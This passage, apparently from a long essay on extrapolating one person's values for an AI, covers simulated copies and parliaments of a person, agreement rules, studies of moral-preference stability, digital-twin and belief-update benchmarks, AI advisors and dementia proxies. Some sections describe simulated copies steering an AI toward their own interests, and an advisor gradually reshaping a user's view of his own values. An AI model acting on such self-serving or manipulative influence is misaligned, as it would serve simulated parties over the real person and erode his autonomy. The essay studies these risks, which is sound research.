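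A better answer is that members of this parliament don't need equal votes. Real voters deserve a say because they must live with the result, but most of Fred's versions will never exist outside the model, so their votes matter only as evidence about him. If the four kinds of travel lead to the same verdict for the same reason, the AI should count them as roughly one piece of evidence. But this answer assumes that there is already a fact about what is good for Fred. If Carlsmith is right that no such fact exists until we have chosen a procedure, the AI has nothing to check the votes against.

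### Consulting a simulated person

One way to avoid choosing among many versions is to specify a single process exactly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic idea as a formula, in which *w* is a possible world:

U(w) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection

An AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U. Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity, because the designer specifies a process for finding the right values instead of listing them.

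Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to specify the extrapolation process precisely enough for an AI to use. Suppose Fred is the person it consults. The designers collect detailed data about his brain and define a mathematical model that fits the data. They also define an imaginary situation in which this model of Fred can use a computer with unlimited power. He can take as long as he likes, give himself pleasant surroundings and create simulated colleagues. At the end, the process produces a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. The AI can reason about the probable result without running the process, just as we can predict that Fred wouldn't reward an AI for torturing people.

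Christiano thinks this was the first precise description of a goal that wasn't obviously terrible, though he doesn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he says other methods have mostly replaced the part about modeling a person from their observed behavior. He thinks the more important idea was to extrapolate by seeing what a person would do in a favorable environment.

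A complete definition specifies which process the AI should follow, and if that process eventually finishes, it gives one answer. But the answer could still depend on accidents, such as whether the person was scanned on Tuesday or Wednesday, or which of two books they read first. A commenter under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where Christiano summarizes the proposal, points out that the simulated person has to build a whole environment from nothing, so early choices about it could affect everything that follows.

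The situation could also make the copy's verdict differ from Fred's. Commenters suggest that the copy might become bitter after years alone, or create an attractive companion and never finish the job. Christiano replies that the copy could make his surroundings comfortable and include other people in them. But Christiano also says that a person who found himself with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realize that he was in a hypothetical situation, and might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Comfort wouldn't prevent that change, and the copy would then disagree with Fred.

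Even if the copy counts as a continuation of Fred, so does the living Fred. An AI would therefore need some other reason to prefer the copy's verdict to his, such as the copy having better arguments.

### What "me" means to a copy

Suppose Fred wants to inherit the family house. His simulated copy remembers the same childhood and also thinks, "I want the house," but the copy's "I" refers to the copy, not to Fred. A commenter under *Formalizing value extrapolation* thinks this could defeat the whole proposal, because if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people will eventually realize it and direct the AI to serve them instead of the people outside the simulation.

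The AI could try to correct for this by replacing "me" in the copy's verdict with "the man we scanned." An animalist would find the correction natural, since Fred's wishes about his own future were always about that organism. On a psychological view, it is harder to say whom they were about. Before the scan, Fred's hopes for his future might reasonably have covered both the man who would leave the laboratory and the copy, just as someone about to undergo fission might care about both resulting people. After the scan, each has his own hopes, and they can't both have the house.

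The correction also fails for wishes the copy acquired later. If the copy has spent fifty years with simulated friends and wants to go on living among them, "keep me running" doesn't mean "keep Fred alive." The AI could use Railton's device and ask what the copy wants for Fred rather than for itself. But then Fred would depend on the copy's goodwill, as he would on a brother's or an old friend's.

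A parliament has the same problem. One commenter suggests that members might prolong the debate because they will stop existing when it ends. They might also argue for whichever life would make Fred most like themselves, or decide that he isn't really them and vote to make his life amusing.

Christiano later preferred to consult people who live in the real world under their AI's protection, or who are at least indistinguishable from such people. But he saw that self-interest could distort their answers too. If the AI compares several possible futures and discards any whose inhabitants say that something went wrong, people who notice a mistake have a reason to keep quiet, because admitting it could mean they never exist.

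### Whether the simulated people have moral claims

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that AI developers should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. These aims can conflict in a detailed simulation of Fred, because a closer reproduction of his mind may better predict what he would want but is also more likely to have experiences of its own.

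Even for one client, a parliament of 100 members who each live through fifty years could contain 5,000 years of experience. If the members are conscious, going mad would harm them as well as lead to bad votes, and ending the simulation might be a kind of killing. Fred's consent may not cover them. Each copy would remember agreeing to the scan, but if the copy is a new person, it was Fred who agreed.

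Christiano's proposal avoids this if the AI only reasons about the simulated people without creating them. It is unclear how much an AI could predict this way. We can often predict that a friend would refuse a bribe without creating a second person in our heads, but predicting what he would think after fifty years of philosophy could require a much more detailed model of him.

Yudkowsky accepts that a rule against sentient models might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals, but he thinks it might matter less for predictions about humanity as a whole. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal, without being able to predict any one person's answer. A similar estimate across Fred's possible versions might be enough for some purposes, but the AI would have to make it with only a rough model of each version. Yudkowsky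 also worries that the rule could bias the results, perhaps on the question of which simulations are sentient.

### Acting only where the versions agree

When extrapolations diverge, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. For one person, this would mean acting on an extrapolated wish only when nearly all versions of that person share it. Requiring every version to agree would be too strict, because one eccentric version of Fred could then block everything, as it could under Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD.

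This rule also makes the allocation of seats less important, as long as the AI checks for agreement within each group. Suppose 97% of the Freds who studied and 93% of those who traveled want him to avoid a certain drug. However the designer divides the seats between the two groups, overall agreement will be between 93% and 97%. If the figures were 80% and 30%, the designer could produce a majority for either side. Agreement is still less informative when the versions are less varied, because versions that all came from the same faulty model of Fred could all share its mistake.

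Many everyday tasks would probably pass this test. Nearly every version of Fred would want the box with the diamond in it, and none would want to drink petrol. The monk, the teacher and the fiddler would also usually want Fred to stay healthy, keep his memory and be able to change his mind, since these are useful in most lives. Savings are useful in most lives too, but the monk might want Fred to give his away. An AI could avoid spending the money while Fred was undecided, but it should not stop him from giving it away once he had made up his mind.

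If the versions agree on little else, the AI has no grounds for choosing between Oxford and Sweden for Fred. Their disagreement could still help him. If nearly all the versions that spent a winter in Sweden decided to stay, and nearly all the others chose Oxford, Fred would know that he could learn a lot from a winter in Sweden. But he might decide not to go if he thought the visit would change his values without teaching him anything.

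Keeping options open has drawbacks. If Oxford's offer expires on Friday and the AI lets it lapse while Fred thinks, it has effectively chosen Sweden. Some choices, such as having children, become harder with age. Others, such as taking a monk's vows, are valuable partly because they rule out alternatives. The AI should therefore be cautious about acting on its own initiative, but leave Fred free to commit himself. When a deadline is close, it should tell him and ask what he wants to do.

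Agreement among the versions of Fred gives much less guidance to an AI that could remake the world for him. Knowing that no version wants a solar system full of paperclips rules out very few possible futures. Fred would have to choose among the rest himself, although his present opinions also depend partly on what he happened to read first. Carlsmith accepts this because he thinks people partly create their values by making such choices. Before deciding, Fred could ask to hear from the versions that disagree. The AI would then have to tell him that the order in which he hears them might affect his conclusion. It would also have to let him choose the order, because otherwise it could use the order to determine what he concludes.

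## How stable people's values are and how well models predict them

An AI that consulted many versions of Fred would have to build them all from what it knew about the actual man, so it would need an accurate record of his current values and a way to predict how he would change. Researchers have tested both, mostly with survey questions and over days or weeks.

People's broad values seem fairly steady. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a paper on simulated societies, summarizes psychological studies in which core values mostly persisted through adulthood, though particular priorities shifted moderately. It adds that people may reconstruct their values differently when applying them to a concrete situation. For example, someone can care about fairness all their life and still be unsure which of two patients should get a kidney.

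### Asking the same question ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how often people contradict themselves when choosing which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people would be less likely to notice.

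In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze. Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided them. Only five people answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because on the divisive pairs people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities.

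Other moral questions give similar results. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

The rate at which a person departs from their usual choice understates how often two of their answers conflict. If Fred departs from his usual choice at random 15% of the time, two of his answers to the same question will disagree about a quarter of the time, because either answer could be the departure.

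### Real change or noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, about two days apart on average, and analyzed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three. Only 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, now with eight features each, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

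Someone who picks the other patient once may simply have slipped. To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random new pairs and measured how often the models agreed, after allowing for agreement by chance. They split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their session models:

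| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on few features from the start, and on fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with more features and gradually narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

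Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that these groups don't separate real change from noise. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been working out what they really thought, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide. People who kept changing the weights may not have formed a view yet, or may prefer to judge each case afresh.

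Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random, because it was greater for harder pairs and for people who used more features. But someone with fixed values and a little noise would probably show much the same pattern. A passing mood won't change Fred's choice if he thinks one patient has a far stronger claim, but it easily could if he thinks the two claims are almost equal.

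Better evidence of real change is that two session models agreed less the further apart their sessions were. Random slips shouldn't depend on whether two days or eight have passed. The effect was small, though, with a correlation of −0.12.

Models fitted to 60 answers also differ somewhat even when the person has not changed. Boerstler and colleagues showed this by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. In their larger study, models trained on different sessions of these simulated answers agreed on about 89% of new pairs. Agreement was about 80% for models of the same real person trained on different sessions, and about 73% for models of two different people. Some of the gap between 89% and 80% may still be noise rather than real change, because the simulated participants never made mistakes in applying their rule.

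Asking people for their reasons can reveal more than recording their choices. In Keswani and colleagues' interview study of kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered when the interviewer asked them to explain their view. They seem to have reflected on the question, but a record of their choices would have shown only an inconsistency. The researchers also conclude that choices alone can't reveal why someone's view changed.

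Unstable answers made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers combined. Its error rate differed by only 5 points between these groups, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

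In three of four tests, the individual networks also became less accurate as time passed after training for people who were unstable on both measures. This is another sign of real change, since a constant amount of noise would make a network wrong equally often at every later date.

An AI acting for Fred should therefore ask him again before it relies on an old answer to a close question. Averaging his answers from several days would cancel out slips, but it would also blur a real change of mind, and the AI would still have to judge which changes ought to count. The experiment can't show how far his values might move over a lifetime, because it lasted little more than a week. Its participants were also ordinary people deciding about hypothetical patients.

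### Foreseeing one's own changes

Fred might be able to tell the AI how he expects to change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people are bad at predicting this. They measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they would change in the next one, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

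This method compares predictions with memories, and either could be inaccurate. If 40-year-olds report more change since they were 30 than 30-year-olds expect by 40, the younger group may be underestimating how much they will change, or the older group may be exaggerating how different they used to be. Jarrett (2013) made this objection in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, published the same month as the study, and asked for data on actual change.

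Harris and Busseri later used such data, from American adults who had answered the same survey in three waves, to compare the life satisfaction people had predicted with what they went on to report. Busseri and Harris (2020) conclude in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* that most people were either accurate or expected too much change. This was a reply to Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), who dispute that conclusion in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*.

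Life satisfaction is not a value. Fred could be exactly as satisfied at 60 as he was at 40 and care about completely different things. So even if Busseri and Harris are right, the dispute gives an AI no reliable amount by which to correct Fred's own forecast.

### Scoring a digital twin

An AI could instead predict Fred's answers with a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a twin as a model built from one person's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would.

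*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers gave each full transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The model then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior. It chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time.

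The participants took the survey again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice. They repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the twins' raw accuracy by this rate and reported that the twins were 85% as accurate at predicting the participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them.

Suppose Fred has a usual answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions, but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time for no lasting reason. If he takes the survey twice, his answers will match on about 82 questions: about 81 where he gives his usual answer both times, and about one where he gives the opposite answer both times. A twin that gave all his usual answers would match a single survey on about 90 questions, and it could do better only by predicting when he would depart from them.

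Now suppose a twin matches him on 70 of the 100 questions. Its scaled score is 70 divided by 82, or 85%. It could get that score by predicting Fred's usual answer to only 75 questions and the opposite answer to the other 25. Because Fred sometimes departs from his usual answers, the twin would match him on about 67.5 of the 75 and about 2.5 of the 25. A coin toss would match 50 of the 100. Scaling is fair because it doesn't penalize the twin for Fred's inconsistency, but an 85% score doesn't mean that the twin predicts 85% of his views correctly.

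### Larger and newer tests

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions about personality, thinking skills and money. They tested the twins on 17 held-out tasks, including classic experiments on biased judgment and a study of what people would buy at various prices.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same participants to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. Of those invited, 1,784 took part. The researchers also ran the language model with no information about the person it was meant to imitate.

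In a November 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, each person's survey answers as well as their interview.

| Test | People | Task | Twins' accuracy | People's own retest | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview twins, 2024 | 1,052 | Social survey | 68.9% | 81.3% | 27.0% (random answers) |
| Survey twins, 2025 | 2,058 | 17 held-back tasks | 71.7% | 81.7% | 59.2% (random answers) |
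| Survey twins on new studies, 2025 | 1,784 | 164 new outcomes | 74.8% | – | 73.4% (same model, no personal information) |
| Interview and survey twins, 2026 | 1,052 | Social survey | 72.8% | 79.5% | 59.3% (most common answer to each question) |

Not all the rows' accuracy figures are comparable, because the two 2025 tests gave partial credit for near misses and the social survey required an exact match. Comparing each twin with the simple alternative in its own row is more useful. In Peng and colleagues' test, hours of personal answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over what the model could guess about anyone. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, did just as well, at 74.6% accuracy.

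The 2026 twins did much better. Always giving the most common answer would score 59.3%, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The twins scored about two-thirds of the way from the first figure to the second. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on the participants' responses scored 75.2%, almost four-fifths of the way.

The better model probably explains part of this improvement, but the task was also easier in one respect. Park and colleagues say that surveys may predict attitudes well because they are "predicting like" from like. They also estimate that, in the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions.

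The twins were much less successful at predicting choices in five economic games, in which people decided how to share money or whether to cooperate. The group's average choice predicted an individual's choices at least as well as any of the prompted twins did. Fred's decision between Oxford and Sweden is probably more like one of these games than another survey question, because it depends on how he would weigh his attitudes against each other in an unfamiliar situation.

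### Right on average, wrong about Fred

A set of twins can reproduce a group's average while telling us nothing about the people in it. Suppose four men rate how much they would like to live abroad on a scale from 1 to 7, and three sets of twins try to predict their ratings:

| | Real rating | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Jack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bill | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
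| Steve | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy | – | 75% | 50% | 75% |

Accuracy here, as in Peng and colleagues' study, is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale. Set 1 gives everyone the same rating and gets the average exactly right. Set 2 has the right average and spread of ratings but assigns them to the wrong men. Set 3 has the wrong average but puts the men in the right order, so it shows that Steve is keener to go than Fred. Yet Set 3 has the same accuracy as Set 1, which contains no information about how the men differ.

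To detect this difference, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. The correlation averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the model without personal information. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which makes them somewhat like Set 1.

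*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tested models on inferring personality traits from people's writing. It likewise concludes that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. Many of the inferred profiles stayed close to what one would guess about people in general, and the clearest exceptions involved particular traits and models.

Park and colleagues' revised study gives stronger evidence that a twin can capture an individual. They compared each twin with the real person and with a generic simulation given no information about that person. Twins given only demographic facts matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The second group therefore captured something particular to each person,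 at least about the attitudes in the survey.

### Answers that nobody has recorded

All these tests check a twin against something the person said or did. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly show how well systems predict held-back responses or reproduce patterns of behavior. A perfect twin of Fred, asked which box he wants, would say box A, as Fred would. To extrapolate his preference, the AI has to depart from that answer and work out that he would prefer box B. It can check this by opening the boxes, but it can't check what he would want after fifty years of reflection, because he has never given that answer.

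Without such a check, a twin's errors can be mistaken for better judgment. Toubia and colleagues asked people about a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but has a 5% chance of killing them. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. The researchers ask whether we should think of twins as "improved" humans. Perhaps many of the people who refused would accept the vaccine after thinking it through. But the language model's answers may simply reflect more trust in medicine than these people have, and would then be the same however long the people thought. The twins' answers fit both explanations equally well.

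Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, come closest to recording people's answers after reflection. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that organizers poll a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and then poll them again. The average opinion often changes substantially.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether five language models could predict how people's views change after deliberation. It used a 2019 event at which 526 American voters studied balanced briefings and deliberated about policy. The models received 13 demographic facts about each voter, then answered the same questions as the voters, with and without the briefing. On questions about the opposing party, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but GPT-5.1 predicted a rise of 0.50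 points. Three other models predicted a fall five to seven times too large, and DeepSeek V3 predicted almost no change.

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Simulated voters from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still became 0.75 points less hostile. The articles had nothing to do with politics, so the shift clearly didn't come from weighing arguments. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since they were given only demographic facts and the main test included no discussion. But it shows that a model can give plausible answers for people as they are now and still be wrong about how those people would change.

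The best test of predictions about individuals is in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, by Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026). They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, then asked again after the participants had read three online comments on each topic. Six language models tried to predict each person's second answer from the same comments and a profile of that person.

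When the models were given a person's first answer, five of the six showed no overall bias. They still missed the second answer by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average, on a five-point scale. The models predicted changes of view that were too frequent and too small, whereas people usually either kept their view or moved further. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Without the first answers, all six models failed, and adding demographic and personality details didn't reliably help.

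These models are older than the one in Park and colleagues' revised study, so newer ones may do better. But reading three comments is very little reflection, and a twin meant to predict the result should at least be more accurate than repeating the person's first answer.

Longer studies measure something different. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses an American survey whose participants answered in six waves between 1986 and 2019, and describes such long-term prediction as unsolved. A twin that succeeded at it could predict how Fred was likely to change over thirty years, but some of those changes might come from learning and others from illness, disappointment or the people he happened to meet.

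Researchers could run a better test by predicting how people will answer after studying the questions for a year, and then asking them again when the year is over. Even this would test only reflection that people can complete in a year. To predict further ahead, an AI would have to start from its own prediction of Fred's views after the first year. Pohl and colleagues found that models fail when they start from views they have generated themselves, and warn that errors could build up over repeated rounds. An AI could limit these errors by checking with the living Fred after each short step, but then it could extrapolate no faster than he could think.

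## AI advisors and proxies that act for one person

A personal AI advisor would talk to Fred most days, so it could often check with Fred himself. It would mostly help him with ordinary decisions, such as what to eat or whether to take a job, rather than remake the world. But it would still have to choose between serving Fred as he is and serving the person he wants to become. A medical proxy, which speaks for a patient who can no longer decide, faces a harder choice of the same sort because the patient can't correct it.

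### The Anchoring Problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an advisor that builds two models of its user. One is a "digital duplicate" of the user at present, and the other represents their aspirational self, the person they wish to be. The advisor could draw on interviews, questionnaires, online activity and fitness trackers. When the user asks a question, it gives the answer it predicts will most narrow the gap between the two. Lang says the advisor would never state what is right, only what it predicts users would tell themselves if they were more like the people they wished they were. That condition is almost the same as one of Yudkowsky's conditions for CEV, but Lang applies it to a product that one person could buy.

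People's aspirations change, and they may be vague or contradictory to begin with. The advisor could "chase the horizon" by following the user's current values and aspirations, or "drop anchor" by holding to the ones they started with. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that always chases lets the user drop any demanding goal as soon as it becomes inconvenient, while one that always anchors may hold a forty-year-old to what they wanted to be at twenty.

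In the main example, the user is staying with a generous host who offers a meat dish, and asks the advisor whether to eat it. Suppose the user is Fred, a lapsed vegetarian who, according to the advisor's model, wants to be a vegetarian again. The advisor reminds him of this. Fred replies that he doesn't recognize himself in the description, or the person he wants to be. Lang gives three possible explanations:

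1. The models are wrong. Perhaps Fred only ever wanted to think more carefully about what he eats.
2. The models were right, but Fred has changed.
3. The models are still right, and Fred is making excuses or doesn't know his own mind.

If Fred is honest and knows himself well, we can tell the first two cases apart by what he says. "I never wanted that" suggests a bad model, and "I no longer want that" suggests a real change. But someone making excuses could say either.

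Lang explains such excuses using the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will. Fred sees the meal in two ways. In the view he endorses on reflection, the taste of meat isn't a reason to eat it at all, but in the other view it is. Deliberation can't settle the conflict because each view leaves out reasons that the other counts. Lang would have the advisor support the reflective view by default but allow exceptions, because a new value can start as a feeling the person disapproves of. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and an advisor that held him to his considered beliefs would have told him to turn Jim in.

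### Does co-reasoning solve it?

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning," in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. If Fred held a value last month, the advisor expects him to hold it now unless something has changed. If he says something has, he should be able to give the advisor reason to believe him, though he needn't prove that the new value is better. The more sudden, significant and unexplained the change, the more explanation the advisor may ask for. It can also ask how he feels. Feeling that he has betrayed himself suggests weakness of will, while feeling that the old aspiration has become foreign to him suggests a real change. The advisor never forbids the meal, and if the answers are inconclusive, it leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

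Suppose Fred explains that after months of staying with poor families, he has come to think that refusing a host's food is worse than eating meat. The advisor would have good reason to revise its model of him, perhaps by treating him as a vegetarian who makes exceptions as a guest. If he says only that vegetarianism is silly and the stew smells wonderful, the advisor would keep its old model and tell him why.

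Co-reasoning handles these two cases well, but many real cases would be less clear. Guilt is weak evidence, because people who have left a strict religion can feel guilty for years about breaking rules they no longer accept. Huck felt guilty too, and Lang accepts that such feelings can mislead. Asking for reasons favors people who are good at giving them. If Fred were articulate, he could invent the story about hospitality on the spot, while someone who had really changed might be unable to say why.

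If an advisor asks for more explanation when a change is abrupt, it is also more likely to miss slow changes, including any it causes. Lang discusses this risk as the "interference problem." People tend to give machines too much authority, so a user might accept a false claim about his own values and then change to match it, and the advisor would find its model accurate the next time it checked.

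The advisor also can't be completely neutral. Lang points out that its designers must build in some theory of how values change, because the advisor can't safely let users rewrite the rules by which it judges their revisions. If it relied on an old rule to justify replacing that rule with a new one, it would lose its grounds for accepting the new rule.

Co-reasoning therefore gives the advisor a sensible procedure for updating its records, but no independent way to tell which Fred is the real one. In the hardest cases, Fred has to decide. Lang partly welcomes this, since he thinks that becoming a different person involves making decisions that nobody else can make for us. This limitation is acceptable in an advisor because Fred can eat the stew whatever it advises. A mistake may result only in an unwelcome reminder, though it would matter more if the same system also ordered his food.

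### The contented patient

Lang leaves open how to design an advisor for someone who can't take part in a long discussion. Dementia is the clearest example, and philosophers were debating which self should prevail in dementia cases long before AI proxies were possible.

Jecker (2016), in *Advance Care Planning*, discusses a patient called Rupina, who has Alzheimer's disease and is content most of the time. Before she became ill, she signed an advance directive refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition, because she didn't want her life to end with a period of dementia. She now has pneumonia, and her doctors must decide whether to give her antibiotics.

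The usual legal answer is to follow the directive. If there isn't one, a surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Surrogates consider the patient's best interests in general terms only when they know too little about the patient's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that lawyers first developed this approach for patients who, unlike Rupina, have no present interests that could conflict with their earlier ones, such as patients who are permanently unconscious.

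The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the earlier self's wishes in 1993. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying oneself, from critical interests, which are interests in what one values becoming real. An experiential interest ends when the enjoyment is no longer possible, so there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she used to love. A critical interest can last even after death, so it makes sense to preserve a boat that a dead sailor cared about, for his sake. Rupina's wish to avoid a demented ending is a critical interest. Dworkin thinks it is still hers, even though she no longer understands it, because she is the same individual and has lost the ability to act from convictions of her own. An animalist would agree that she is the same individual.

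The law professor Rebecca Dresser had raised two objections to this kind of view in 1986. The first was that surrogates can change only the present and the future, so they should do what is best for the patient in front of them. The second drew on Parfit's psychological account of identity. If dementia has destroyed enough of the links between the two selves, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists and has no more right than a stranger to decide what happens to the patient.

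Dementia, though, might not end the earlier woman's existence by Parfit's own criterion until very late. The disease usually develops over years, so a contented patient who still knows her family may be strongly connected each day to herself the day before, which would make her psychologically continuous with her earlier self. She has certainly lost connectedness with the woman who signed the directive, so Dresser's argument is stronger if it relies on that loss and not on the claim that the first woman has ceased to exist.

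Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock would follow the directive even if she had. They think someone who turns into a being that is no longer a person has something like a property right over that successor, as we have over our corpses. But Rupina, unlike a corpse, can enjoy things. In *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser relies on reasons that don't require a theory of identity, namely the shortcomings of deciding in advance and our duty to protect people living with disabilities from choices that would harm them now.

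Jeff McMahan thinks the same individual survives, but that a person's self-interested concern for another stage of life should weaken as the psychological links weaken. The earlier and later Rupina should therefore have little such concern for each other. McMahan still sides with the earlier self, even though this might seem to weaken her directive, because she was rational and autonomous and her part of the life was longer and more unified. He also doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on.

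Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects that McMahan is inconsistent, because the loss of these links should weaken the directive too. McMahan could reply that he is only weighing two sets of interests and finds the earlier set heavier. But then his conclusion depends on how little the patient loses by dying. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake. She adds that many people with moderate Alzheimer's still value things, such as their families, even if they are too confused to act on those values without help. For a patient as contented as Rupina, this seems to deserve more weight than McMahan gives it.

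Jecker tries to avoid the question of identity. Even if the first Rupina has ceased to exist, the patient is her successor, with the same body, home, family and possessions. Jecker thinks this gives the first Rupina a standing like that of a close relative. The two also share a "narrative self," so decisions should help to make the whole life a meaningful story. But Jecker also says it would be imprudent to act in a way one's successor has reason to reject, and the patient has reason to reject dying of a treatable illness. The comparison with relatives is also awkward, since few people would let a daughter refuse antibiotics for her mother to make the family's story more meaningful.

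An AI proxy acting for Rupina would get these instructions:

| View | What the proxy should put first | Antibiotics for Rupina |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | The values she formed while autonomous, which are still hers | Withhold |
| Dresser | The present patient's well-being | Give, unless treatment would distress her too much |
| McMahan | The earlier self's weightier interests | Withhold |
| Jaworska | The present patient's interest in surviving | Give |
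| Jecker | The story of the whole life, including her present needs | Probably withhold |

### A predictor built from one person's records

Most patients leave no advance directive, or leave one that doesn't cover what happens to them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding.

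Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's wishes from a survey of people with a similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that even an accurate statistic about young women wouldn't respect S as an individual. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized version, which they call the P4. Developers would take a language model and fine-tune it, meaning that they would train it further on text by or about one person. They could use several kinds of material:

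- emails, blog posts, social media activity and health records
- the person's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices in specially designed experiments or games that force trade-offs between values
- answers from relatives, most likely after the person has lost capacity

The P4 would predict which treatments the patient would want and how the patient would want others to decide, including how much say to give the family. It would also estimate how certain the patient was about each preference and how strongly they held it.

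In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to published criticisms. Starke and Jox worry that the model might fall back on the majority view in its original training data, as some digital twins seem to do. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly the personal material counts, and that only testing will show whether this is enough. Other critics point out that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. People also do this when they talk to doctors, so it is a reason to use several sources and to let people exclude any they dislike.

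Some critics also think that respecting patients requires understanding their reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could cite evidence for relatives to judge, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. This would help if the email existed and the model hadn't taken it out of context.

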